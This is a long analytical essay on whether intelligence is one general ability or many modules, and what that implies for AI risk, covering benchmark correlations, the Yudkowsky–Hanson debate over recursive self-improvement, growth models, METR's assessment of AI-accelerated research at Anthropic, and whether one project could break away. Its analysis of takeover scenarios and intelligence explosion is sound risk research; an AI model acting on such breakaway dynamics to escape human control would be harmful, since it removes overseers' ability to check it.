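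He also subtracts the general factor from the scores and finds that the remainders are mostly negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as evidence that, beneath the general factor, abilities trade off against one another. But the subtraction by itself produces almost the same number. When five tests contribute about equally to the general factor, each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, just as nobody can be above their own average in every subject. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about −0.25, whatever the models are like.

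Models that do better at competition mathematics than the general factor predicts also tend to do better than predicted at graduate-level science. The same is true of school arithmetic and writing code. These look like real groups of abilities below the general factor, similar to the broad abilities that psychologists find below g in people.

### Uneven ability inside one model

AI models that are better at one thing also tend to be better at others, even though each model is far more capable in some areas than in others. The same could be true of a class of children. If they all sang much better than they drew, but ranked in the same order at both, the rank correlation between the two abilities would be perfect although every child was uneven.

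Mathematics is one of AI models' strongest abilities. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The next month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for checking proofs, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

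AI agents score lower on ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives them real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

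These percentages aren't on the same scale, and matching a professional in each trade is a demanding standard. The projects come from fields as different as architecture, video and data analysis, and very few freelancers could do 41 percent of them. The index therefore shows that AI falls well short of a whole market of specialists, but not that it is less versatile than a person.

AI models' weakness at judging research is harder to excuse. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one below it. With only 92 pairs, luck often moves a score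 by five points either way, so the rerun doesn't show that models got worse, but it also gives no sign that their judgment of research improved along with their mathematics.

The contrast supports the skeptics' claim that being brilliant at one intellectual task doesn't make a system good at all of them. But it is only partly reassuring for anyone worried about AI. A system that is excellent at mathematics and programming but can't tell good safety research from bad might help people build more powerful AI sooner than it helps them control it.

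Some gaps also close quickly. R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1 percent when ARC Prize launched its games, which come without instructions. Within months, Astra had a nearly perfect run with OpenAI's software, so the low scores were not proof of a permanent weakness.

### People and models on one scale

Models' abilities look more uneven when compared with people's than when compared with other models'. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that can no longer hold one. People found it hardest to remember which boxes they had opened, and did almost perfectly with a record of their moves. Models had the full record from the start, yet several scored near zero on the harder picture version. Adding a written description to the picture raised GPT-5's score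 from 0.63 to 0.99 on one version, though the description contained no new information.

Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tended to do worse where people did worse. The other eight showed no such relationship, or the opposite one. Scores on a set of picture puzzles also barely correlated (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks, though the three adapted tests together correlated with that average at 0.86. The study had only eleven human participants on two of the tests and used models that are now a generation or more old. But it shows how a general factor can hold for familiar tests and fail to extend to a new one.

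*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, written in August 2026, describes an attempt to put people and models on one scale and explains why it fails. Most people do nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single score can't rank people above those models on the puzzles and below them on the science.

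The post therefore uses four scales, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests, which together predicted missing scores much better than a single scale did. By this measure, the best models were above every group of people on scientific knowledge. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but were still behind experts. However, the data covered only 6 percent of the possible pairings of test-taker and test, and the calculation settled on these scales only after the post added assumptions about which groups of people and which models were likely to be better. The forecast that models would reach experts on the puzzles in spring 2027 also predates Astra.

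Unity of correlation therefore holds well among people and among language models, but poorly in a sample that includes both. Alexander's critics raised this problem when they said that g exists because people are built alike.

### Whether training carries over

Benchmark scores could be highly correlated because one ability lies behind many tasks or because companies work on many tasks at once. Epoch AI calls these the "deep" and "contingent" explanations, and the scores would look much the same under either. If the deep explanation is right, a developer can only raise one underlying ability, and everything improves with it. If the contingent explanation is right, each ability needs its own unrelated work, and developers pay for all of it because customers want all the abilities.

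After the general component, Epoch AI found a second one that was higher for models good at long practical tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognized this as the profile of Anthropic's Claude models, so the component was named "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since skill at code evidently didn't make the models top-level at mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, and Claude has since improved a lot at mathematics.

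AI companies' spending may be better evidence. Epoch AI notes that these companies invest heavily in practice environments for particular industries, which would make little sense if training on mathematics and code were enough to make a model good at accounting. But their models might also be improving broadly.

Other results suggest limits on how far gains in one ability carry over to others. Companies teach models to reason step by step largely on mathematics and programming problems, where software can check the answers. But when Haznitrama and colleagues turned this reasoning off in four models, the models did better on a set of multiple-choice text puzzles, apparently because long reasoning gave the wrong answers more chances to distract them. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) cites similar cases in which extra reasoning lowered accuracy or larger models did worse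 than smaller ones. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, notes that Astra made no large gains over its predecessor on biology tests, which would be odd if its abilities had all risen together. However, refusals to answer dangerous questions make those scores hard to interpret.

On the other side, Astra learned to play ARC Prize's games, though nobody had built it for them. In Krakauer's data, scores in competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.86 after he removed the effect of release date. This could be because training in mathematics helps with physics and chemistry, or because the companies that spent the most on mathematics also spent the most on science.

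Epoch AI suggests testing whether an unusual ability that companies haven't trained for follows the general component. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training data contained. Even clear evidence for the contingent world wouldn't mean progress was about to stop. Developers could keep paying for improvement in one field after another, and the models would become very broadly capable. But each gain would take money and time, which fits Hanson's expectation of many separate advances better than it fits a sudden jump.

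Two recent papers propose explanations for why models learn so unevenly. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes this to the training data. Text records what people wrote but little of the mental activity that produced it, so models are unreliable at abilities that leave few traces in writing. More text of the same kind wouldn't fix this, so the paper proposes collecting data on how people think as well as what they do.

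*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes an experiment small enough for the researchers to know exactly what the task required. They generated boards of records that could be used to calculate five sums. The type of the next board depended on the first sum and on a setting carried over from earlier boards. The researchers trained networks only to predict what came next, then examined what the networks had learned about the sums. The networks had learned the arithmetic unevenly, which explained some of their prediction mistakes.

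This is a toy experiment, and most real tasks can't be divided so neatly, but it gives both sides reason for caution. When the networks learned one task, they also learned part of another, as believers in carryover would expect, but only part. Some of the scattered mistakes had a common source, so uneven results aren't by themselves evidence of many separate modules.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe systems that combine superhuman ability with surprising failures as "strange" intelligence. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which surpass people in some ways and fall far below them in others. They call an intelligence familiar to the extent that it works and behaves like ours, and strange to the extent that it doesn't. A dog's mind is more familiar to us than an octopus's. AI is stranger than either because it has a different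 structure and history and doesn't need to find food.

Their main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that had labeled it correctly will label it as something else with high confidence. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the program never understood anything, but later experiments showed that programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, such as seeing movement in a still drawing, which nobody takes as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

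They overstate their case when they follow the psychologist Howard Gardner in saying that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in people. That claim is hard to reconcile with the average correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 between mental tests. Their case is stronger when they compare people with machines, because a single scale can't consistently rank one above the other.

Their conclusion limits what either side can infer from a single test. If a system proved the Riemann hypothesis, a doomer couldn't take that as evidence that it could also run a company or manipulate a government. Nor can a skeptic infer from a silly mistake that a system is harmless, because a strange intelligence could keep making silly mistakes however capable it became. Schneider also warns that anyone who expects AI to become just like us before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard, since that stage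 might never come.

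## Whether there is one place to improve intelligence

An AI that is brilliant at mathematics but poor at judging research is less worrying if its weaknesses will last for decades. How long they last depends on how quickly the project that owns the AI can improve it. The danger also depends partly on whether rivals and governments can keep up. Hanson argued in 2014 that there is no one place to improve intelligence, so no project could improve it quickly. Yudkowsky had made the opposing case in 2013 in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

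### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky's paper is about what he calls returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its thinking to write better algorithms or to get more and faster computers. Either lets it do more thinking in the next round, and he asks how much more. He doesn't claim to know precisely. He wants people on each side to write down the curve of returns they believe in, so that others can compare the curves with history and rule some out.

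One argument for low returns comes from computer science, where many problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance. Suppose an AI that does w units of thinking improves by log(w). With base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units produce an improvement of 3. If the AI adds those 3 units to its thinking and tries again, it improves by 3.0013, so reinvesting the gain achieves almost nothing. In this scenario engineers could build a machine as clever as von Neumann, but it wouldn't be worth the money. The easy discoveries would be gone, and millions of von Neumanns would get little more done than one.

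Yudkowsky bases his case for high returns partly on evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that better brains did not become exponentially harder to find. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. It is also weak evidence about engineering, because natural selection and human researchers face different obstacles. His other argument is better. It extends his point about Engelbart's mouse to farming and science: none of these inventions let people rebuild their own brains, the way an AI might rebuild itself.

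The speed of growth depends on how long each round of improvement takes, as well as on how much it yields. Yudkowsky takes his number k, the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible, from the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's k was 1.0006, and its output doubled only every two minutes because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons were released late, as short-lived by-products broke down. With the same k but no late neutrons, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

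An AI improvement that requires a new chip factory is like a late neutron, because it takes years. A software improvement might take days and stay inside the company. A sudden takeover by one project therefore requires large gains from software, or from hardware that the project can quickly buy or steal. If most gains depend on factories, markets and other people's inventions, the result looks more like the economy-wide growth that Hanson expects.

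### A growth equation

A simple equation expresses much of the disagreement as one number, r:

dI/dt = cI^r

The variable I is the AI's ability to improve AI, and dI/dt is how fast that ability is growing. The constant c sets the initial speed, and r measures how strongly greater ability speeds up further growth. Chalmers's self-amplifying capacity G would work equally well as I, which need not be intelligence in general.

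Suppose ability starts at 1 and c is 0.1 per year, so ability grows by about 10 percent in the first year. The table shows what happens for three values of r.

| Ability after | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 years | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 years | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.0 |

When r is below 1, ability keeps growing but takes longer and longer to double. With r at 0.5, it reaches 4 after twenty years and 9 after forty. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and ability doubles about every seven years. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. With r at 2, ability reaches 10 after nine years and 100 about eleven months later, and the equation makes it infinite at the end of year ten. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the AI would first run short of something the equation leaves out, such as chips.

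Hanson's view is close to r = 1 for the world economy. If AI cut the economy's doubling time from fifteen years to three months, as he thinks it could, c would be sixty times larger but r would stay the same. Yudkowsky expects r to be well above 1 inside a single project, at least until the project has used up the improvements it can make without new factories.

This may be hard to settle with data. The first row of the table shows that after one year the three curves differ by less than 1 percent, even though one of them is about to grow explosively.

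### When many parts are necessary

Research needs more than ability. As an illustration, suppose AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of m and leaves the rest as slow as before. The whole then speeds up by:

1/((1 − s) + s/m)

Suppose a project needs 100 days of work and m is 100. If s is 0.5, fifty of those days shrink to half a day and the other fifty remain, so the project finishes about twice as fast. If s is 0.9, the project takes 10.9 days, which is about nine times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could at most double the speed in the first case and multiply it by ten in the second.

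Hanson's view of the mind implies that a single improvement can speed up only a small share of mental work. Even if a breakthrough made 500 of a thousand equally important modules a hundred times faster, the whole mind would get only about twice as fast, and someone would still have to improve the other 500. Yudkowsky's view implies that a single improvement can speed up nearly all mental work, because he thinks most tasks share the same underlying work.

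The formula also shows how gradual automation could have a sudden effect. Raising s from 0 to 0.5 doubles the speed, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 takes the speed from about 9 times the original to about 50 times. People could watch machines take over one research task after another for years, much as Hanson expects, and see most of the acceleration at the end.

The formula may be too strict because it assumes nobody can work around the slow part. Yudkowsky points out that uranium bricks won't try to push a control rod back out, whereas an intelligent agent looks for ways past whatever is slowing it down. A laboratory with plenty of thinkers and few computers could plan its experiments more carefully or run smaller ones. Multiplying the inputs together, as in the formula for Cowen's five factors, allows for this substitution. With such a formula, if thinking and experiments matter equally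 and the supply of experiments is fixed, the pace of research is proportional to the square root of the amount of thinking.

The choice between these two models makes a large difference. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the total research effort of AI systems could grow about 25-fold a year, tenfold from greater efficiency and 2.5-fold from more chips. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. If AI and human effort were equal at the start of a year, their total would be about 13 times as large by the end. If experiments are half the work and can't be sped up, this increase makes research 1.9 times as fast. Under the square-root rule, it makes research 3.6 times as fast.

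The paper predicts that mathematics and computer science will speed up most, and that fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, will speed up less. AI research is somewhere in between, because it is done on computers but its experiments can use a great many of them.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study of how much AI is speeding up research at a leading company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's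 *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests two explanations for the 1.4 figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how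 far the result extends to messier work.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be improving at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, rather than 1.9 times. METR thinks other causes were more important than AI in late 2025. Anthropic likewise credited human researchers with the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview.

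Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", because it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment more than on its published numbers. One reason to trust that judgment is that METR's staff seem to have found more than they expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that they had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

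The assessment is good evidence that AI now helps to improve AI, an idea that Hanson's blacksmith comparison makes sound absurd. It is weaker evidence that there is one place to improve intelligence, because a combined score would also rise faster if AI helped many engineers fix many separate weaknesses.

### From a doubling to an explosion

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold. Researchers look for what Anthropic has called compute multipliers, discoveries that let a company get more ability from the same computing power. Companies also make progress by buying more chips.

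According to industry figures in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.5-fold a year in early 2025, or 2.2 doublings. Better methods added the equivalent of a further ninefold increase, or 3.2 doublings, for a total of about 5.3 doublings a year. Doubling that pace would take 10.7 doublings a year. If hardware still supplied 2.2 of them, better methods would have to supply 8.5, about 2.7 times as many as before. Under the square-root rule, researchers would have to work about seven times as fast.

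Cotra raises her own estimate to about tenfold, because easy discoveries run out sooner when everyone works faster. She describes a tenfold speed-up as each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up.

These figures are very uncertain. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times, the same calculation gives a speed-up of only about 2.8. Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6, though that estimate came before Anthropic announced Mythos and didn't cover the rest of the research.

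Still, if Cotra is roughly right, both sides are partly correct. AI has made one of the most important kinds of work several times faster, but slow experiments and a limited supply of chips have kept the overall pace from more than doubling. Under the same assumptions, doubling the pace again would require researchers to work about 37 times as fast as they did without AI, even before counting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

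METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That is a big assumption, because the same doubled pace could leave either a little or a lot of room for further acceleration. AI could have made half the work a hundred times faster, in which case it can add almost no more speed until it takes over other parts. Or it could have made 90 percent of the work a little over twice as fast, which leaves room for a tenfold speed-up.

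Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets if it observes AI doubling the pace of progress or expects it to. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already passed this threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

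### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) looks at individual tasks as well as overall progress. The company estimated how long each task would take a person and how often its agents finished it without help. In October, agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

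If the two-to-four-hour tasks were all of research, and every success took no time, the bottleneck formula would give a maximum speed-up by a factor of about 1.3 in March and 1.9 in October. The real effect could be smaller, because researchers probably choose tasks that suit the agents and must spend time finding the failures. It could also be larger, because agents can help with tasks they can't finish alone.

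Agents also did better at some tasks than others, succeeding 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. Both tasks are part of the same company's work on the same software, so the gap gives some support to Hanson's idea of separate parts that improve at different speeds. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, while OpenAI still described people as central to AI development.

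By contrast, Google DeepMind's October safety report on its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI was automating some parts. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and a larger organizational effort.

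On November 29, though, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the laboratory, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. In that weak sense, Kavukcuoglu could be right without contradicting the October report, because AI can be a major factor in each new model while other bottlenecks keep the overall pace steady. Things may also have changed in two months. An interview remark is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, but companies have some incentive to avoid finding acceleration in safety reports and to emphasize it in interviews.

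The three companies used different methods, so their results can't be used to rank them. Together, the results are strong evidence that AI does a substantial part of AI research, but how much faster research is going overall remains uncertain. The estimates range from no significant change at Google to about twice the previous pace at Anthropic.

### Whether one project can keep its gains

So far the leading companies have stayed close together, at least in the models they release. On September 30, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's model 53 points on an index of overall ability, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and one more than its GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's previous model outside its cheaper Flash line, released more than seven months earlier, had scored only 30. Google caught up in a period when, by its own assessment, AI had not significantly sped up its research as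 a whole.

The gap has since opened again. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (November 2026), from the same testing firm, gives Anthropic's model 65 points, 12 more than Google's. If Google kept gaining at the pace of those seven months, it would make up the difference in about four months. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese developers and are also some months behind. Lags of this size are roughly what Hanson's argument about leaks and shared parts predicts.

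But even if a rival stays the same number of months behind, the leader's advantage in ability can grow. If progress doubles in speed, a six-month lag amounts to what used to be a year's progress. Suppose that, in the growth equation, a rival follows the leader's path exactly one year later. With r = 1, the leader is always about 11 percent ahead. With r = 2, the leader is 20 percent ahead in year five, twice as able in year nine, and three times as able six months after that.

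Public scores also leave out models that companies haven't released. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, and that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guesses that AI companies use about 10,000 times as much computing power on their own AI as outside users do. Even if that figure is much too high, a rival with access to the same public model wouldn't have the same capacity for research.

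Companies also avoid much of the disadvantage that Hanson expected from secrecy by selling one model while they use a better one for research. They can't avoid all of it, because customers will leave if a competitor sells a better model.

Anthropic's redactions fit both views. The company evidently thinks it knows things that would speed up its rivals, so valuable ideas can stay inside one project for a while. But it hides them because rivals could use them, and such ideas tend to spread.

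### One method and several leaders

Yudkowsky predicted that broad ability would come from improving a general method, and that a single project would get far ahead of all the others. People often accept or reject these two predictions together.

The prediction about method has held up well. A compute multiplier that makes training more efficient can raise many skills at once, just as extra computing power does. In that sense there are one or a few places to improve intelligence, and Hanson was wrong to say there are none. He was closer to the truth about how the improvement happens. Researchers find many multipliers, each usually giving a modest gain, and still work separately on particular skills. OpenAI's 79 and 25 percent show that skills don't all improve evenly.

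The prediction that one project would overtake the world has not come true, as far as is publicly known. In 2008 Hanson argued against a version of foom in which a small team does this from a basement. That version now looks very unlikely, because experiments on leading models need more computing power than such a team could get.

A breakaway by one of the largest companies is harder to rule out. Nearly all the evidence that capability spreads comes from years when people did most of the research. If AI does most of the research, a company with the best unreleased model and the most chips will have an advantage that rivals can't gain by hiring its researchers. METR's figures suggest that this may have begun at Anthropic, but one year of a faster trend can't show whether r is above 1. For now, it is most reasonable to expect a small group of leading companies to trade places, though a breakaway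 is more likely than it was a year ago.

Several companies could also advance at the same pace and leave everyone else behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the last century's events happen ten times as fast, while people still think at their normal speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Competition between companies would not give a government in that position more time.

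## Who stands where, and how well the question divides them

If the dispute over AI risk were mainly about what intelligence is, people's views on intelligence would predict their views on AI risk. The table below lists both views for the main people in the debate. A blank cell means the works listed contain no clear position.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the percentages for Yudkowsky, Christiano and LeCun. P(doom) is the usual shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Alexander gave his figure in a 2023 post, *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who works on AI safety, described the dangers he expects in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, wrote *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023).

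| | Correlation | Mechanism | Improvement | Agency | View of the risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Almost 100% (Yudkowsky) | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) |
| Ruthenis | | Yes, all or nothing | | Yes | Very pessimistic | *Least Forgiving Take* (2023) |
| Shapira | | | Yes | Yes | Shares Yudkowsky's view | Debate with Hanson (2024) |
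| Bostrom | | | Yes | Likely | Serious | *Superintelligence* (2014) |
| Christiano | | | Gradual | No, many systems | About 50% | *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) |
| Alexander | Yes | | Yes, through computing power | | About 33% | *We're Not Platonists* (2023) |
| Smith | | | | | Much more worried than in 2023 | Noahpinion (2026) |
| Marcus | | No | | | Fears unreliable AI more than superintelligence | *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023) |
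| Drexler | | No | Yes, but widely shared | No | Real but manageable | *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019 report) |
| Hassabis | | Yes | | | Serious but manageable | Reply to LeCun (2025) |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | | | Partly | | Manageable by limiting AI's power | *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) |
| Hanania | Yes, in people | | | | Doubted a takeover, with low confidence | Essay on paperclips (2023) |
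| Cowen | | | | | Unpersuaded | Yglesias (2026) |
| Chollet | | In a limited sense | Up to a limit | | Doubts an intelligence explosion | Essay (2017), posts (2026) |
| Pinker | Yes, in people | No | No | No | Separate hazards, each with its own fix | Debate with Aaronson (2022) |
| Kelly | No, across species | | No | | Dismisses it | Essay (2017) |
| Caplan | | | No | | Scoffs at extinction | Econlib (2013), second bet (2026) |
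| Hanson | Yes, but modules explain it | No | No | No | Below 1% | Review of Bostrom (2014), debate (2024) |
| LeCun | | No | | No | 0% | Podcast and paper (2025–26) |

The improvement column comes closest to separating the camps. Yudkowsky, Soares, Shapira, Bostrom and Alexander all think that some kind of work improves nearly every ability, and all are worried. Hanson, Pinker, Kelly and Caplan deny this, and none expects a takeover soon. Views on correlation don't separate the camps, since Pinker and Hanania accept the g factor but aren't alarmed by it.

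Most of these people entered the debate by arguing from a view of intelligence to a view of the risk, or by attacking someone who had. A table of them will therefore show a stronger connection between the two views than exists among everyone with an opinion about AI.

### Realists and pluralists

Oldenburg and colleagues think the connection exists throughout AI research. They define intelligence realism by three claims: a single universal process constitutes intelligence in every system, science can discover that process, and we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Intelligence pluralists reject all three. They think that intelligence consists of many processes with no common measure, that each makes sense only in the setting where it developed, and that ranking different systems is therefore impossible or meaningless.

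Desert ants illustrate the dispute. An ant far from its nest tracks the distances and directions it has walked and uses them to calculate a straight line home. This works well on flat sand but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist says that ants and people have different solutions to the same problem, finding a path under uncertainty. A pluralist answers that the shared problem exists only in the mind of the scientist who describes it.

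Few researchers say which view they hold, so the paper offers an eight-row rubric for inferring it from what they do, such as how they build benchmarks and explain failures. A researcher who averages scores across subjects, calls one system more intelligent than another, and expects more data to fix a model's mistakes shows signs of realism. One who scores each subject separately and takes the mistakes as proof of a fundamental mismatch shows signs of pluralism. A middle column covers mixed cases.

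The same results can then mean opposite things. In 2023 a group at Microsoft took GPT-4's breadth as a sign of early general intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had warned against such claims, borrowing an old comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and reports progress toward the moon. (Mitchell was writing in 2021, before GPT-4 existed, so the two sides weren't literally looking at the same evidence.)

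Oldenburg and colleagues say realism leads people to fear one superintelligent agent, to look for safety methods that work on any system, and to favor laws based on how capable a model is. Pluralism, they say, leads people to worry about many separate harms, such as biased software in criminal courts, lost jobs and misinformation, and to favor separate rules for each use. They cite the European Union's AI Act as an example of the pluralist approach, but they rely on an analysis of the 2021 draft. The final law also has rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful ones, so it evidently combines the two approaches.

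The paper infers researchers' beliefs from their research habits, without surveying them, and those habits often have more ordinary explanations. A company may average its test results because customers want one number. The rubric also includes a row for which risks a researcher worries about, and counts concern about AGI as a sign of realism. If the realists identified this way turn out to fear superintelligence, that is partly because such fear helped classify them as realists.

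Chollet is easy to misclassify. The paper treats his ARC tests as a realist benchmark, which they are in the sense that they put people and machines on one scale. But he has denied that general intelligence exists, and he is among the least alarmed people in the debate. Yudkowsky and Soares are also hard to place. They fear catastrophe, but because they define intelligence by performance, they needn't believe in the realists' single universal process.

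The authors allow for some of this. They describe a spectrum and say that a person can believe in one universal process yet still test each ability separately. They also concede that the word "intelligent" stops being useful if it applies to every creature that survives in its niche, and suggest that pluralists ask other questions, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents. This suggestion weakens the inference from pluralism to calm about AI, because someone can give up on ranking minds, ask only whether a particular machine is dangerous, and still be frightened by the answer.

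### People who combine the views differently

I. J. Good believed in a single scale of intelligence and wanted the ultraintelligent machine built soon. Hassabis defends the idea of general intelligence and sees it as a reason both to build AI and to be careful. He runs a company that is trying to create general intelligence, and in 2023 he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

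Drexler holds nearly the reverse combination. He developed his view of intelligence as a resource in a 2019 report on what he calls comprehensive AI services, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He imagines AI systems that together can do any task, including creating new AI systems, with no self-improving agent among them. To design a bridge, people might have one service propose plans, another look for flaws and a third estimate costs, then pick a plan themselves. The collection would be as capable as any superintelligence and could improve just as fast.

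Drexler doesn't conclude that this world is safe. People could use the services to make weapons, and somebody might build a dangerous agent anyway. But he argues that a well-prepared society would already have defenses of comparable ability. He agrees with Yudkowsky that AI can improve AI very quickly, and with Hanson that no single mind has to own the result, but he disagrees with both about how worried to be. The weak point in his argument is that it depends on preparation. Having separate services would do little to protect a society that hadn't used them for defense.

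Marcus has long described the human mind as a clumsy patchwork, most fully in his 2008 book *Kluge*, and he has spent years pointing out what language models can't do. He still signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. He argued that a machine doesn't have to be superintelligent to cause serious trouble if it is unreliable and millions of people use it. He sees AI's unevenness as part of the danger, because people wouldn't depend on a system that was weak at everything.

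But he doesn't reject AGI as a goal. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) lists him among the people whose definitions include a version of the coffee test, in which a machine has to walk into an ordinary kitchen and make coffee. OpenAI's definition counts economically valuable work, while others leave out physical tasks. The paper warns that critics of AGI risk treating it as a more uniform idea than it is. Two people who call AGI nonsense may be rejecting different things, and one of them may still expect a machine that takes most people's jobs.

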